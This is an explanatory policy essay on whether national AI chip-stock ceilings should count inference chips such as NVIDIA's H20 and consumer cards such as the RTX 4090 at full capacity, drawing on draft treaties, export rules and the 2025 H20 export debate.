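# Whether limits on AI chip stocks should count inference chips and consumer graphics cards differently from training chips

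## What a chip ceiling counts, and how training and inference load a chip

Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, processors that specialize in large matrix calculations. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Many proposals for limiting AI development target this hardware because a frontier model needs thousands of these chips and only a few firms can make them. One such measure would be a chip-stock ceiling, a limit on the total AI computing hardware that a country or company may hold, regardless of use.

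Some AI chips suit training, the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior). Others suit inference, which means running a finished model to produce outputs. Graphics cards, which many people own for playing games, can do some of both. A ceiling could count all these chips by capacity, or it could apply looser limits to those that seem less dangerous. The choice depends partly on whether the design that makes a chip good at inference also makes it bad at training.

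### Stocks, clusters and training runs

Existing proposals mostly limit something narrower than a country's total stock of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. It also requires any group of co-located or networked chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity to be in a facility open to inspectors. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100, a data-center chip from 2022. Neither rule caps the number of chips a country may own, so a signatory could hold a million H100s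 as long as they were in declared facilities and did permitted work.

Time connects these limits, because total FLOP is speed multiplied by duration. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, sixteen of them need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so the draft can leave clusters of that size unmonitored. Elon Musk's company xAI had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s (a later version of the same chip) in its Colossus fleet in June 2025, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Those 200,000 chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour and a half at their theoretical peak, or in a few hours at the efficiency real training runs reach.

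That speed is the main argument for limiting stocks. A party with a great many chips in lawful use can break a limit on training runs before anyone else has time to react. Scher and colleagues discuss this "breakout" problem and accept some of it because they want existing AI services to keep running; they rely on monitoring and enforcement instead. A stock ceiling would address the problem directly by capping the total computing speed a party could turn to a forbidden run. But it would restrict harmless work just as much, because a chip used to answer customers' questions takes up the same allowance as a chip used to train a new model. Much of the pressure to treat some chips more leniently comes from this restriction on harmless work.

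### Counting weights

A ceiling on the number of chips alone would not work well, because a party could multiply its computing power many times over by replacing old chips one for one with newer ones. By the speed measure in US export rules, one of NVIDIA's current Rubin GPUs is about 59 times as fast as an H20, which NVIDIA designed for China to fit under US export thresholds. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, set its limits in displacement, so a large battleship used up more of a navy's allowance than a small one.

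For chips, the counterpart of tonnage is a counting weight, which is how much one chip of a given type counts toward the ceiling. The total is the number of chips of each type times that type's weight, summed over all types, and it has to stay below the ceiling.

Under a full count, a chip's weight is its capacity in H100-equivalents. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, would have a weight of about 0.33. A discount multiplies that weight by a fraction, so with a fraction of one half the card would count for about 0.17. An exemption sets the weight to zero, so a party may hold any number of the cards. A regulator needs only the chip's specifications to apply a full count. To apply a discount or an exemption, it also needs a test of what makes a product an "inference chip" or a "consumer card". For a discount, someone must also justify the size of the fraction.

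US export law already contains an exemption of this kind, though it covers exports, not holdings. The rule in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) exempts chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centers, if their speed is below a threshold. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists this "designed or marketed" test as one of the rule's criteria, along with total performance and performance density, which is performance divided by chip area. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so their cluster limit applies to any chips that someone could configure to train or run AI.

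### How training loads a chip

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the chips run a new batch of text, often millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), through the model layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the numbers that represent the text by large matrices of parameters. The model outputs a prediction for every next token, and the software measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and calculates each parameter's gradient, which is how the error would change if that parameter moved slightly. Finally, the software adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

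Nearly all of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on batches of 4 million tokens therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 4 million operations per step, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁸. Because all the tokens are available at once, a chip can fetch a block of parameters from its memory and use it on thousands of tokens before it needs the next one. Memory can supply parameters fast enough, so arithmetic speed limits how fast training runs. IFP also treats processing speed as the typical bottleneck in training.

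One chip would take far too long, so developers split the batch among groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model. Each group computes gradients from its share of the text, and the groups must average these gradients before the update. At two bytes per gradient, the 70-billion-parameter model produces 140 GB of gradients at every step. H100s exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's chip-to-chip link, at 900 GB/s (450 GB/s in each direction), so they can send 140 GB in about a third of a second. The same transfer takes 45 seconds over a 25 Gbit/s link, the speed above which Scher and colleagues' draft treats separate machines as one cluster. If 1,024 H100s share the batch, they finish a step's arithmetic in under two seconds, so on the slower link they would spend more than nine-tenths of their time waiting, at least when the groups synchronize at every step, as they do in ordinary training.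 The share of time spent waiting grows as more chips split the work.

Training also takes a lot of memory, because the chips have to hold the parameters, the gradients and the running averages that guide each update. Together these commonly take about 16 bytes per parameter. For the 70-billion-parameter model that comes to 1,120 GB, the memory of 14 H100s. Fast links let developers spread this over many chips, so limited memory per chip is more an inconvenience than a barrier.

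### How inference loads a chip

Inference uses only the forward pass, but it has two phases that load a chip very differently. In the first, the chip processes all of the prompt's tokens together, much as in the forward pass of training, and how fast it can do arithmetic again limits the speed. The chip caches intermediate results for each token so that it does not have to recompute them.

Then the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. For every new token the chip has to read the parameters from memory all over again, and it does very little arithmetic with each. Suppose the same 70-billion-parameter model takes one byte per parameter, 70 GB in all. NVIDIA gives the H100 a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, so a single reading takes about 21 milliseconds, which limits the chip to some 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token, 140 billion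 operations, takes the same chip 0.07 milliseconds. For more than 99% of the time its arithmetic units sit idle. (Many current models use only part of their parameters for each token, which shrinks both numbers.)

Operators narrow the gap by serving many users at once, since one reading of the parameters can yield a token for each of them. On the figures above, an H100 would need about 300 simultaneous users before arithmetic became the limit. But each conversation has its own cache, which the chip must store in memory alongside the model and read for each token, so memory tends to run out first when conversations are long. IFP describes inference as usually limited by memory bandwidth, and NAND Research, an analyst firm, attributes the extra bandwidth in Google's latest inference chip to the same limit.

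Fast links to the outside world hardly matter for inference because the chips output text, but a large model still needs fast links among the few chips that hold it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference by grouping 128 chips with fast internal links and giving the group enough external bandwidth for inference tokens but too little for training gradients.

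### From a datasheet to a counting weight

US export rules reduce a chip's speed to one number, its total processing performance (TPP). The Federal Register gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry usually counts this as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process, and on many chips halving the length doubles the speed, so multiplying by the length puts different formats on one scale. The rule's example is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip can reach with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

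Manufacturers' datasheets often quote speeds "with sparsity", which assume that half the numbers in a matrix are zeros the chip can skip. The rule uses the dense speed, which doesn't assume this. For the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) at 16 bits with sparsity. Half of that is 989, and 989 × 16 = 15,824, the TPP of one H100-equivalent. The same number appears in Scher and colleagues' draft as the combined speed of 16 H100s in TFLOP/s, because that calculation multiplies 989 by 16 chips instead of 16 bits.

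Where a chip handles several bit lengths, the rule uses whichever gives the highest TPP. This matters little for the H100 but a good deal for newer chips. The Rubin GPU reaches 17,500 TFLOP/s at 8 bits, a TPP of 140,000, but only 4,000 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, which would give a TPP of 64,000. It counts as nearly nine H100s by the 8-bit figure and four by the 16-bit figure. Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits "or" a TPP of 15,824, as if the two were interchangeable. That holds for an H100, but a treaty that covers Rubin GPUs would have to pick one.

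### Six chips compared

| Chip | Type | TPP | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM) | Data center | 15,824 | 1.00 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
| H200 (SXM) | Data center | 15,824 | 1.00 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
| H20 | Data center, for China | 2,368 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
| RTX 4090 | Consumer | 5,285 | 0.33 | 24 GB | 1.01 TB/s | PCIe Gen 4, 64 GB/s |
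| RTX 5090 | Consumer | 6,704 | 0.42 | 32 GB | 1.79 TB/s | PCIe Gen 5, 128 GB/s |
| Rubin GPU | Data center, current | 140,000 | 8.85 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | NVLink, 3,000 GB/s |

PCIe is the standard slot that connects a card to the rest of a computer. The H200 row uses figures from NVIDIA's specification page, and the Rubin row uses figures from NVIDIA's page for the rack that houses it. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* lists higher Rubin bandwidths of 22 TB/s for memory and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink. The RTX 4090's TPP is based on the dense 8-bit speed of 660.6 TFLOP/s in NVIDIA's paper on that generation of cards.

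NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page advertises 3,352 "AI TOPS" for the card. The tables in NVIDIA's paper on the newer cards show that this is a 4-bit speed with sparsity. Halving it to remove the gain from sparsity, then multiplying by 4 for the bit length, gives 6,704. The 8-bit speed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* gives the same result. The card's memory bandwidth is calculated from its 512-bit memory interface at 28 Gbit/s per line, the rate of the RTX 5070 Ti. The H20 figures come from the trade press. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* has the speeds, and Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* gives the same figures for memory, bandwidth and NVLink.

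The H20 is unusual in having only about 15% of the H100's TPP but 20% more memory, 19% more memory bandwidth and the same NVLink speed. It reads the parameters of the earlier 70 GB model in 17.5 milliseconds, so it can serve a single user about 57 tokens per second, compared with 48 for the H100. Past roughly 40 simultaneous users, if their conversations are short, the H100 is faster because the H20 is limited by its slower arithmetic. The H20 is slower throughout training, and it takes nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100.

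TPP leaves out memory and interconnect, so an H200 counts the same as an H100, although it has 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth. An RTX 4090 counts more than twice as much as an H20, although the H20 has four times the memory, about four times the memory bandwidth and 14 times the interconnect speed. Scher and colleagues argue that operations per second matter more than other specifications, but their cluster limit also covers memory, at 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s. A cluster of H20s exceeds the memory limit at 14 chips, whereas a limit on TPP alone would allow 106.

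### What the label "inference chip" means

Google has announced separate chips for the two workloads but still lists both as coming soon. *Our eighth generation TPUs*, by Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, presents the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. According to figures in heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, the inference chip has a third more memory than the training chip (288 GB against 216), about a third more memory bandwidth, and 80% of the training chip's peak speed at 4 bits (10,100 TFLOP/s against 12,600). If those are dense speeds, the TPU 8i has a TPP of at least 40,400, more than two and a half times that of the H100. Its ratio of TPP to memory bandwidth would then be almost exactly the same as the H100's, and IFP found in December 2025 that developers had trained most of the recently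 published frontier models on chips of the H100's generation.

Vahdat writes that "both chips can run various workloads", and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page describes the TPU 8i as optimized for inference and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which the model produces many answers, a program or another model grades them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Much of that work is generating tokens, so a chip with plenty of memory bandwidth suits it well. The page also announces another chip, the TPU 8tx, for confidential inference and recommends it for small-scale training too.

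Some hardware is much more specialized for inference. The Groq 3 LPU, an inference accelerator that NVIDIA pairs with Rubin, has about 80 TB/s of memory bandwidth but only about 500 MB of memory per chip, according to Hashrate Index. Holding the 70 GB model would take 140 of these chips, and holding everything needed to train it would take more than 2,000. Chips that could not practically be used for training are mostly still a proposal, and Scher and Thiergart list them among the technologies whose development would have to start early. The H20 and the TPU 8i can both run a backward pass, and "inference" describes either their balance of speed, memory and bandwidth or the heading under which a company markets them.

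## The case for exempting consumer cards and discounting inference chips

The case for exempting consumer graphics cards is mostly about enforcement. These cards sit in millions of homes, where a regulator would struggle to count them and could hardly monitor their use. Data-center inference chips such as the H20 are much easier to count. Those who want looser limits on them argue instead that running existing models is valuable and less dangerous than training new ones, or, in the US debate over exports, that a slower chip is safe to sell.

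### Why consumer cards might be exempt

Aarne and Petrie (2025) make a detailed case for exempting consumer cards in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of a report for ARIA, a British government research agency. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed security processor that would sit with an AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and report what the chip does or stop it from breaking agreed rules. In the broadest version, every new data-center chip above some speed would carry a flexHEG, and an international body would register older chips that lack one. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider whether consumer cards need a flexHEG or registration, rather than how many chips a country may hold.

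Aarne and Petrie concede that gaming cards may well be fast enough to qualify as AI chips. They write that NVIDIA's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful than its data-center chips and are arguably better value. Governments could exempt the cards, register them, or ban their sale to the public. Aarne and Petrie think exemption would likely be enough, provided governments make reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness for large-scale computing and to stop any one party from stockpiling them for clusters.

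Aarne and Petrie start with the buyers who could do the most harm, states and large companies. Such a buyer would need a great many cards, and they expect intelligence agencies and data-center inspectors to notice quickly. The buying would become more obvious as the buyer's share of the world's cards grew, and they doubt that enough cards exist for a serious stockpile anyway. Governments that wanted more assurance could pick cards at random and ask distributors for proof that ordinary consumers bought them.

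Everyone else would have only enough computing power to run a model or fine-tune one (train it a little further on new examples). Aarne and Petrie expect little danger from this as long as flexHEGs also keep the parameters of powerful models from leaking. A criminal group with fifty gaming cards, for example, would then have no very dangerous model to run on them.

They also consider what would happen if small amounts of computing power turned out to be dangerous after all. Governments could require guarantee processors on new gaming cards, but recalling the old ones would likely be impractical, so malicious users could keep using them. There are certainly many old cards, since NVIDIA put the installed base of its GeForce gaming line at 100 million users in its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Aarne and Petrie conclude that the administrative burden of restricting new cards and the harm to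 trade and access would outweigh the benefit, and that police and intelligence agencies would have to deal with the danger either way. The argument weakens with time, because old cards break and new ones are faster, so a limit on new sales could matter a good deal after ten years even if it achieved little in the first.

In a footnote, they suggest a cheaper measure, a small tax on general-purpose capability or on features such as high-bandwidth networking. Their model is the games console, which contains a capable chip but makes it hard to run arbitrary software. If most buyers chose the untaxed, limited product, fewer of the cards in circulation would be useful to a stockpiler.

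Exempting gaming cards from a chip-stock ceiling creates a problem that Aarne and Petrie don't face. They rely on bulk purchases looking suspicious, but if gaming cards counted for zero, a company could openly buy a hundred thousand of them without breaking any rule. The exemption would need a second rule, for example that an RTX 4090 counts for nothing in a home computer but for its full 0.33 H100-equivalents in a cluster. The stockpiling condition is in effect such a rule. Under it, the regulator wouldn't have to count home computers but would still have to find the clusters.

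### How visible a stockpile would be

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tested the assumption about stockpiling in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, which simulates Chinese buyers acquiring as many high-end consumer cards as they can through 2035. The paper estimates that a well-resourced effort could gather hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, over ten years. Better policy and enforcement might cut the total by roughly two-thirds.

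The results support Aarne and Petrie in one respect. IAPS considers it implausible that buyers would invest massively and keep broad access to the market, as in the most extreme scenario, because imports on that scale would likely provoke US countermeasures. The baseline scenario fits their argument less well. In it, buyers import cards legally and try not to provoke stricter controls, which IAPS considers likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeed and US policy on consumer cards stays much the same. At the RTX 4090's weight, 300,000 cards would equal about 100,000 H100-equivalents, half the size of xAI's Colossus fleet in June 2025.

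Buyers also have a financial reason to use consumer cards for AI. IAPS estimates that a high-end consumer card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-center GPU and offers three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. NVIDIA's driver license forbids the use of many of these cards in data centers, which helps explain why large Western companies avoid them, but the license would probably not deter a government that had decided to break a treaty. According to news reports cited by IAPS, Chinese workshops already refit gaming cards with more memory for AI work, and resellers have been stockpiling them.

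IAPS expects such a stockpile to be enough to replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but too little to keep up with the frontier. It would probably add up to a fifth or less of the computing power of the AI chips that China makes itself. (Whether so many cards could work together efficiently is a separate technical question. IAPS thinks the obstacles are manageable with a lot of engineering.)

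Despite these numbers, IAPS advises the US government to keep the distinction between data-center and consumer chips for now, because it knows of no technical definition that chip designers could not get around. It hopes the distinction will eventually be replaced. For now, it wants officials to monitor where the cards go and to refuse exports to blacklisted companies, as well as exports of any future card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads. That last condition makes the exemption more provisional than the one Aarne and Petrie have in mind. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a more recent study of how to verify AI agreements, covers only AI accelerators and leaves to further research whether consumer cards could produce violations.

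### Which danger the ceiling is for

Even a small stockpile might matter if the ceiling exists to keep a particular capability out of reach, such as expert help with biological weapons. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given capability about threefold each year. In their example, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. If that rate continued, the number would fall to around 120 H100s in 2026, equivalent by TPP to 370 RTX 4090s, a purchase that intelligence agencies would probably not notice.

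Aarne and Petrie answer that the same algorithms also help the owners of large clusters, so whoever has the most computing power should still have the strongest models and can use them to build defenses against weaker ones. An agreement should then only need to govern the most advanced models at any given time, and can let older capabilities spread. They also think that training models that are very powerful for their time across large numbers of home computers will probably never be feasible.

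The exemption is therefore much easier to defend if the ceiling is meant to slow the leaders than if it is meant to keep everyone from reaching a fixed capability. It also depends on defenses keeping up with attacks, which Aarne and Petrie expect but cannot guarantee. Their assumption about leaks is already in doubt, because developers such as DeepSeek in China publish the parameters of strong models for anyone to download. A group that wants to misuse one of those models doesn't have to train it and needs only enough hardware to run it.

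### Intrusion into private hardware

Another argument for exempting gaming cards is that counting them could extend checks to people who are not stockpiling anything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. It covers only computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months, partly because a hundred high-end gaming cards have the same computing power as 33 H100s, measured by 8-bit speed. A state that wanted to verify how others use tens of AI chips would therefore have to verify that nobody was secretly assembling a hundred gaming cards.

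Some proposals do set limits that low. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute covers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 48 RTX 4090s would exceed that threshold, and a visual-effects studio could own that many for ordinary rendering.

Small amounts of computing are also harder to measure. Inspectors often sample or estimate activity from physical signals such as power use, and Baker and colleagues point out that a small violation can fall within the margin of error. They suggest that leaving small-scale computing alone could even be an advantage, because it limits the potential for government overreach. But they acknowledge that it isn't clear a frontier model has to run at large scale to be dangerous.

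Scher and Thiergart describe the same conflict. If owners could pool gaming cards for a large training run, as cryptocurrency miners already pool their hardware, verification would be a major problem, and government efforts to prevent pooling might seriously threaten privacy. They hope that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would expose any large attempt, which would let governments leave individual owners alone.

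How far this applies to a ceiling depends on what the regulator has to find out. Baker and colleagues want to know what people do with their chips, which nobody can check without some access to the hardware. To enforce a national ceiling, a regulator needs only the total number of chips. A government could estimate the number of gaming cards in the country from manufacturers' sales records and subtract them from the national allowance without entering anyone's home. A ceiling on each company would be more intrusive, because the regulator would have to know who owns which cards and whether a company was hiding some under other people's names.

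The estimate would, however, use up part of the country's allowance. A million RTX 4090s would count as 334,000 H100-equivalents, even though nearly all of the cards would be running games. A government might reasonably ask for an exemption for that reason, even if it had no worries about privacy.

An exemption would also have to be updated as products change. Baker and colleagues avoid defining "large-scale" by today's leading chips because industrial hardware may become consumer hardware in later years. If a treaty exempted "consumer cards" without a speed limit, the exempt stock could grow every time NVIDIA released a new generation. A fixed speed limit would avoid that, but ordinary gaming cards would eventually exceed it.

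In January 2025, NVIDIA objected to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule, which would have capped AI chip exports to many countries. Ned Finkle, the company's vice president of government affairs, said the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware". A company source told The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, that it would make it harder for countries to build capacity for "non-frontier AI use cases". NVIDIA had sales at stake, but the argument for treating inference chips leniently starts from the second objection.

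### Leaving room for existing models

A ceiling would restrict inference as well as training, and inference takes an enormous amount of computing. On its May 2025 earnings call, NVIDIA reported that Microsoft had processed over 100 trillion tokens in a single quarter, five times as many as a year earlier. At two operations per parameter per token, a 70-billion-parameter model would have needed 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to handle all of them, 14 times the size of the training runs that the draft treaty bans. At the same efficiency, chips that can do this much inference in three months could do a banned training run in about a week. Any ceiling low enough to prevent that training run would therefore also prevent inference on this scale.

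Scher and Thiergart hope that an agreement could permit some AI activities while restricting others. They say the ideal would be chips that cannot practically do the forbidden work, because society could then benefit from inference without the risk. They add that this requires the risk to come from training and not from the inference that the agreement allows.

This suggests weighting each chip under a ceiling by how much it would add to a forbidden training run. A chip that could not train at all would have a weight of zero. If a chip reached only half the training speed that its TPP implied, the regulator could justify a discount of one half. Engineers could measure this fraction, at least for the training methods known at the time.

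By this principle the H20 may not need a discount, because its weight under a full count is only 0.15. A party that uses one H100-equivalent of its allowance on an H100 gets 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The same allowance provides nearly 27 TB/s if used on H20s, eight times as much. A full count by TPP therefore already allows plenty of inference capacity, as long as parties choose chips with high bandwidth relative to TPP. To justify a further discount for the H20, its supporters would have to show that 0.15 overstates its value for training. Google's TPU 8i would not get the H20's advantage under a full count, since its ratio of TPP to bandwidth is about the same as the H100's.

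A discount also relies on inference chips continuing to be used for inference. Chips such as the H20 and the TPU 8i can also train models, so someone has to detect when their owners switch them to training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds a similar gap in US export controls. The controls depend on verifying how buyers use chips after the sale and on stopping restricted parties from combining slower chips, but they provide no way to do either. This gap would matter more with a discount, because a party would be allowed to hold more of the chips to begin with.

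The boundary between training and inference is also blurry. Baker and colleagues consider the distinction too coarse for verifying most of the rules they study. One reason is that developers increasingly train new models on text generated by existing ones. A data center could spend months producing training data and truthfully report that all its chips were doing inference.

The condition about risk may be the hardest to satisfy. Scher and Thiergart expect that running existing models will at times pose substantial risk, and they think governing AI would then be much more difficult, since even a laptop can run a small model. In those periods, a chip's inference speed would be a reason to give it more weight rather than a discount.

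### The 2025 case for selling the H20

The US government and NVIDIA argued publicly for lenient treatment of the H20 in 2025. The government stopped sales of the chip to China in April and said in July that it would license them again. The dispute was about whether NVIDIA could export the chip, and the license requirement did not limit China's total computing power.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, made the commercial case on the May earnings call. He told investors that China would develop AI with or without American chips, so the question was whether one of the world's largest AI markets would run on American platforms. He said that half of the world's AI researchers are in China and that the platform that wins there is positioned to lead globally. He also argued that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition would only make them stronger. NVIDIA had a financial stake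 in the argument. It had written off $4.5 billion because of the April restrictions, expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter, and thought the Chinese market for AI accelerators would grow to nearly $50 billion. When NVIDIA announced in July that sales would resume, it quoted Huang as saying that "every civil model should run best on the U.S. technology stack".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar argument more bluntly in a CNBC interview reported by Quartz. He called the H20 NVIDIA's fourth-best chip and said the US wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build, so that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Lowe's *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025), White House AI adviser David Sacks called the H20 a "deprecated chip" on the same day and wanted to take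 market share from China's Huawei, whose Ascend chips compete with NVIDIA's. President Trump called the H20 "obsolete" in August when he confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue, according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025). Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025) noted that Lutnick also linked the sales to negotiations over rare earth minerals.

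Officials defended selling the H20 to China on the grounds that it is slow by American standards and that Chinese buyers would otherwise turn to Huawei. Huang told investors that China already had the computing power to "train and deploy advanced models". None of these statements depends on inference being safer than training.

Neither reason supports a discount under a ceiling. Counting chips at full capacity already gives a slow chip a low weight. If a ceiling covers all the AI chips in China, Huawei's Ascends count toward it, so each H20 would take up allowance that Chinese buyers could have used for Ascends. The US would then have a commercial interest in whose chips filled the allowance, but that doesn't justify counting an H20 at less than its capacity.

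Critics of the sales drew the opposite conclusion from the H20's strength at inference. John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in July that the H20 should be compared with the chips China could get at home in large numbers. By that standard, he considered it a powerful inference chip and far better than anything China made. The same month, twenty national security experts wrote to Lutnick, in a letter on the website of the advocacy group ARI, that the H20 is optimized for inference and that inference is behind the recent gains of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They also objected that Chinese orders for the H20, worth $16 billion, were using up components and factory capacity that American developers needed for better chips.

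Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a similar split over US policy. One camp wants to move to a "sliding scale" and sell China more, to deepen its dependence on American technology. The other concluded from DeepSeek's success that controls should expand to cover less advanced inference chips such as the H20, because China needs them to deploy its models widely.

An NVIDIA spokesperson told Nextgov that the H20 would not enhance anyone's military capabilities and that the administration had "full visibility and authority over every H20 transaction". But a transaction record identifies the first buyer and doesn't show how the chip is used a year later. The commercial argument also weakened, because developers cannot become dependent on chips that their own government tells them not to buy. China's internet regulator barred domestic technology companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips in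 September 2025, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. By December, Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting our chips", in reference to the faster H200, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

### A ceiling without a discount

No published proposal appears to give inference chips a reduced weight in a national ceiling. The nearest thing to a national ceiling is Moolenaar's proposal to hold China's aggregate computing power to 10% of that of the United States, counting both the chips China makes and those it imports. He made it in a second letter to Lutnick, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) released in August. The US would approve or refuse each export license according to how much the sale would add to China's total. It could do this without China's agreement, but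 it could not enforce the limit if Chinese factories alone pushed the total above 10%.

Moolenaar shares Lutnick's aim of keeping China dependent on American hardware, and under the proposal in his letter China could still buy chips slightly better than its own. He also wanted the aggregate limit because a rule about individual chips cannot prevent what he called "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips". His test for individual chips would use memory bandwidth and interconnect speed along with TPP and performance density. Bandwidth and fast links are the H20's strengths, so it would be more likely to fail this test than one based on TPP alone, which is the opposite of a discount.

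The letter does not give a unit for aggregate computing power, and the choice of unit would make a large difference. It puts American deployments at around 14 million AI chips in 2025. If every chip counted equally, a 10% allowance would be 1.4 million chips. China would have about 210,000 H100-equivalents if it filled that allowance with H20s, or 1.4 million if it used H200s.

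## The case for counting every chip by its capacity

If every chip is counted by its capacity, the regulator doesn't have to decide what each chip is for. Supporters of this approach doubt that anyone can reliably distinguish between types of chip, and some also think the capacity to run models is worth limiting in itself.

### A limit on clusters, whatever the chips

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets its cluster limit without regard to product type. Scher and colleagues define AI chips broadly enough to include hardware that was not designed for AI but could be repurposed for it, and leave a more precise definition to an annex. Because they see no "bright line" around AI chips, they would require monitoring for any "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of chips with more total computing speed, or more total memory, than 16 H100s. Governments would have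 120 days to move all such clusters into declared facilities.

Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 Gbit/s in total, or if someone has networked them to work on a task together. Three H100 servers with eight chips each form a covered cluster if they are in the same building. Two such servers are exactly at the limit, so they are not covered.

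Under this rule, 48 RTX 4090s in one room are monitored, but a gaming card in a home computer is not, because the holding is small. The draft makes this distinction without defining a consumer card. A manufacturer also gains nothing by marketing a chip differently, whereas marketing could matter under the US rule that exempts some chips "not designed or marketed" for data centers.

The draft does rely on chip types in one place. The treaty's governing council could limit how many AI chips factories make each year, so that countries can replace old chips and expand modestly but not stockpile. This is the closest the draft comes to a ceiling on stocks, and the cluster test can't be applied to it because a chip leaving the factory isn't yet part of a cluster. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could recognize today's AI chips by their specialized circuits for matrix multiplication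 and their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory packaged next to the processor). Gaming cards have the circuits but use ordinary graphics memory, so a production limit that covered only chips with both features would exclude them but include the H20.

### The two tests

The computing test adds up the TPP of all the chips in a cluster and compares the total with a limit of 253,184, which is 16 times the TPP of an H100. The memory test compares the chips' total memory with a limit of 1,280 GB. A cluster that exceeds either limit needs monitoring. The table applies both tests to the six chips compared earlier.

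| Chip | Most chips allowed by computing speed | Most chips allowed by memory | Most chips allowed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| H20 | 106 | 13 | 13 |
| RTX 4090 | 47 | 53 | 47 |
| RTX 5090 | 37 | 40 | 37 |
| Rubin GPU | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The two tests disagree most about the H20. Each H20 has a TPP of 2,368, so a computing test alone, with its threshold of 253,184, would leave 106 of them unmonitored. But each also has 96 GB of memory, so adding a fourteenth chip raises the total from 1,248 GB to 1,344 GB and crosses the memory threshold.

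Those 106 chips would have 424 TB/s of memory bandwidth, about eight times as much as 16 H100s. Thirteen H20s have 52 TB/s and 16 H100s have 54, so the memory test removes almost all of the H20's advantage at inference. It also distinguishes the H200 from the H100, which TPP cannot do. IFP points out that the two contain the same processor die, but the H200 has six stacks of newer memory while the H100 has five.

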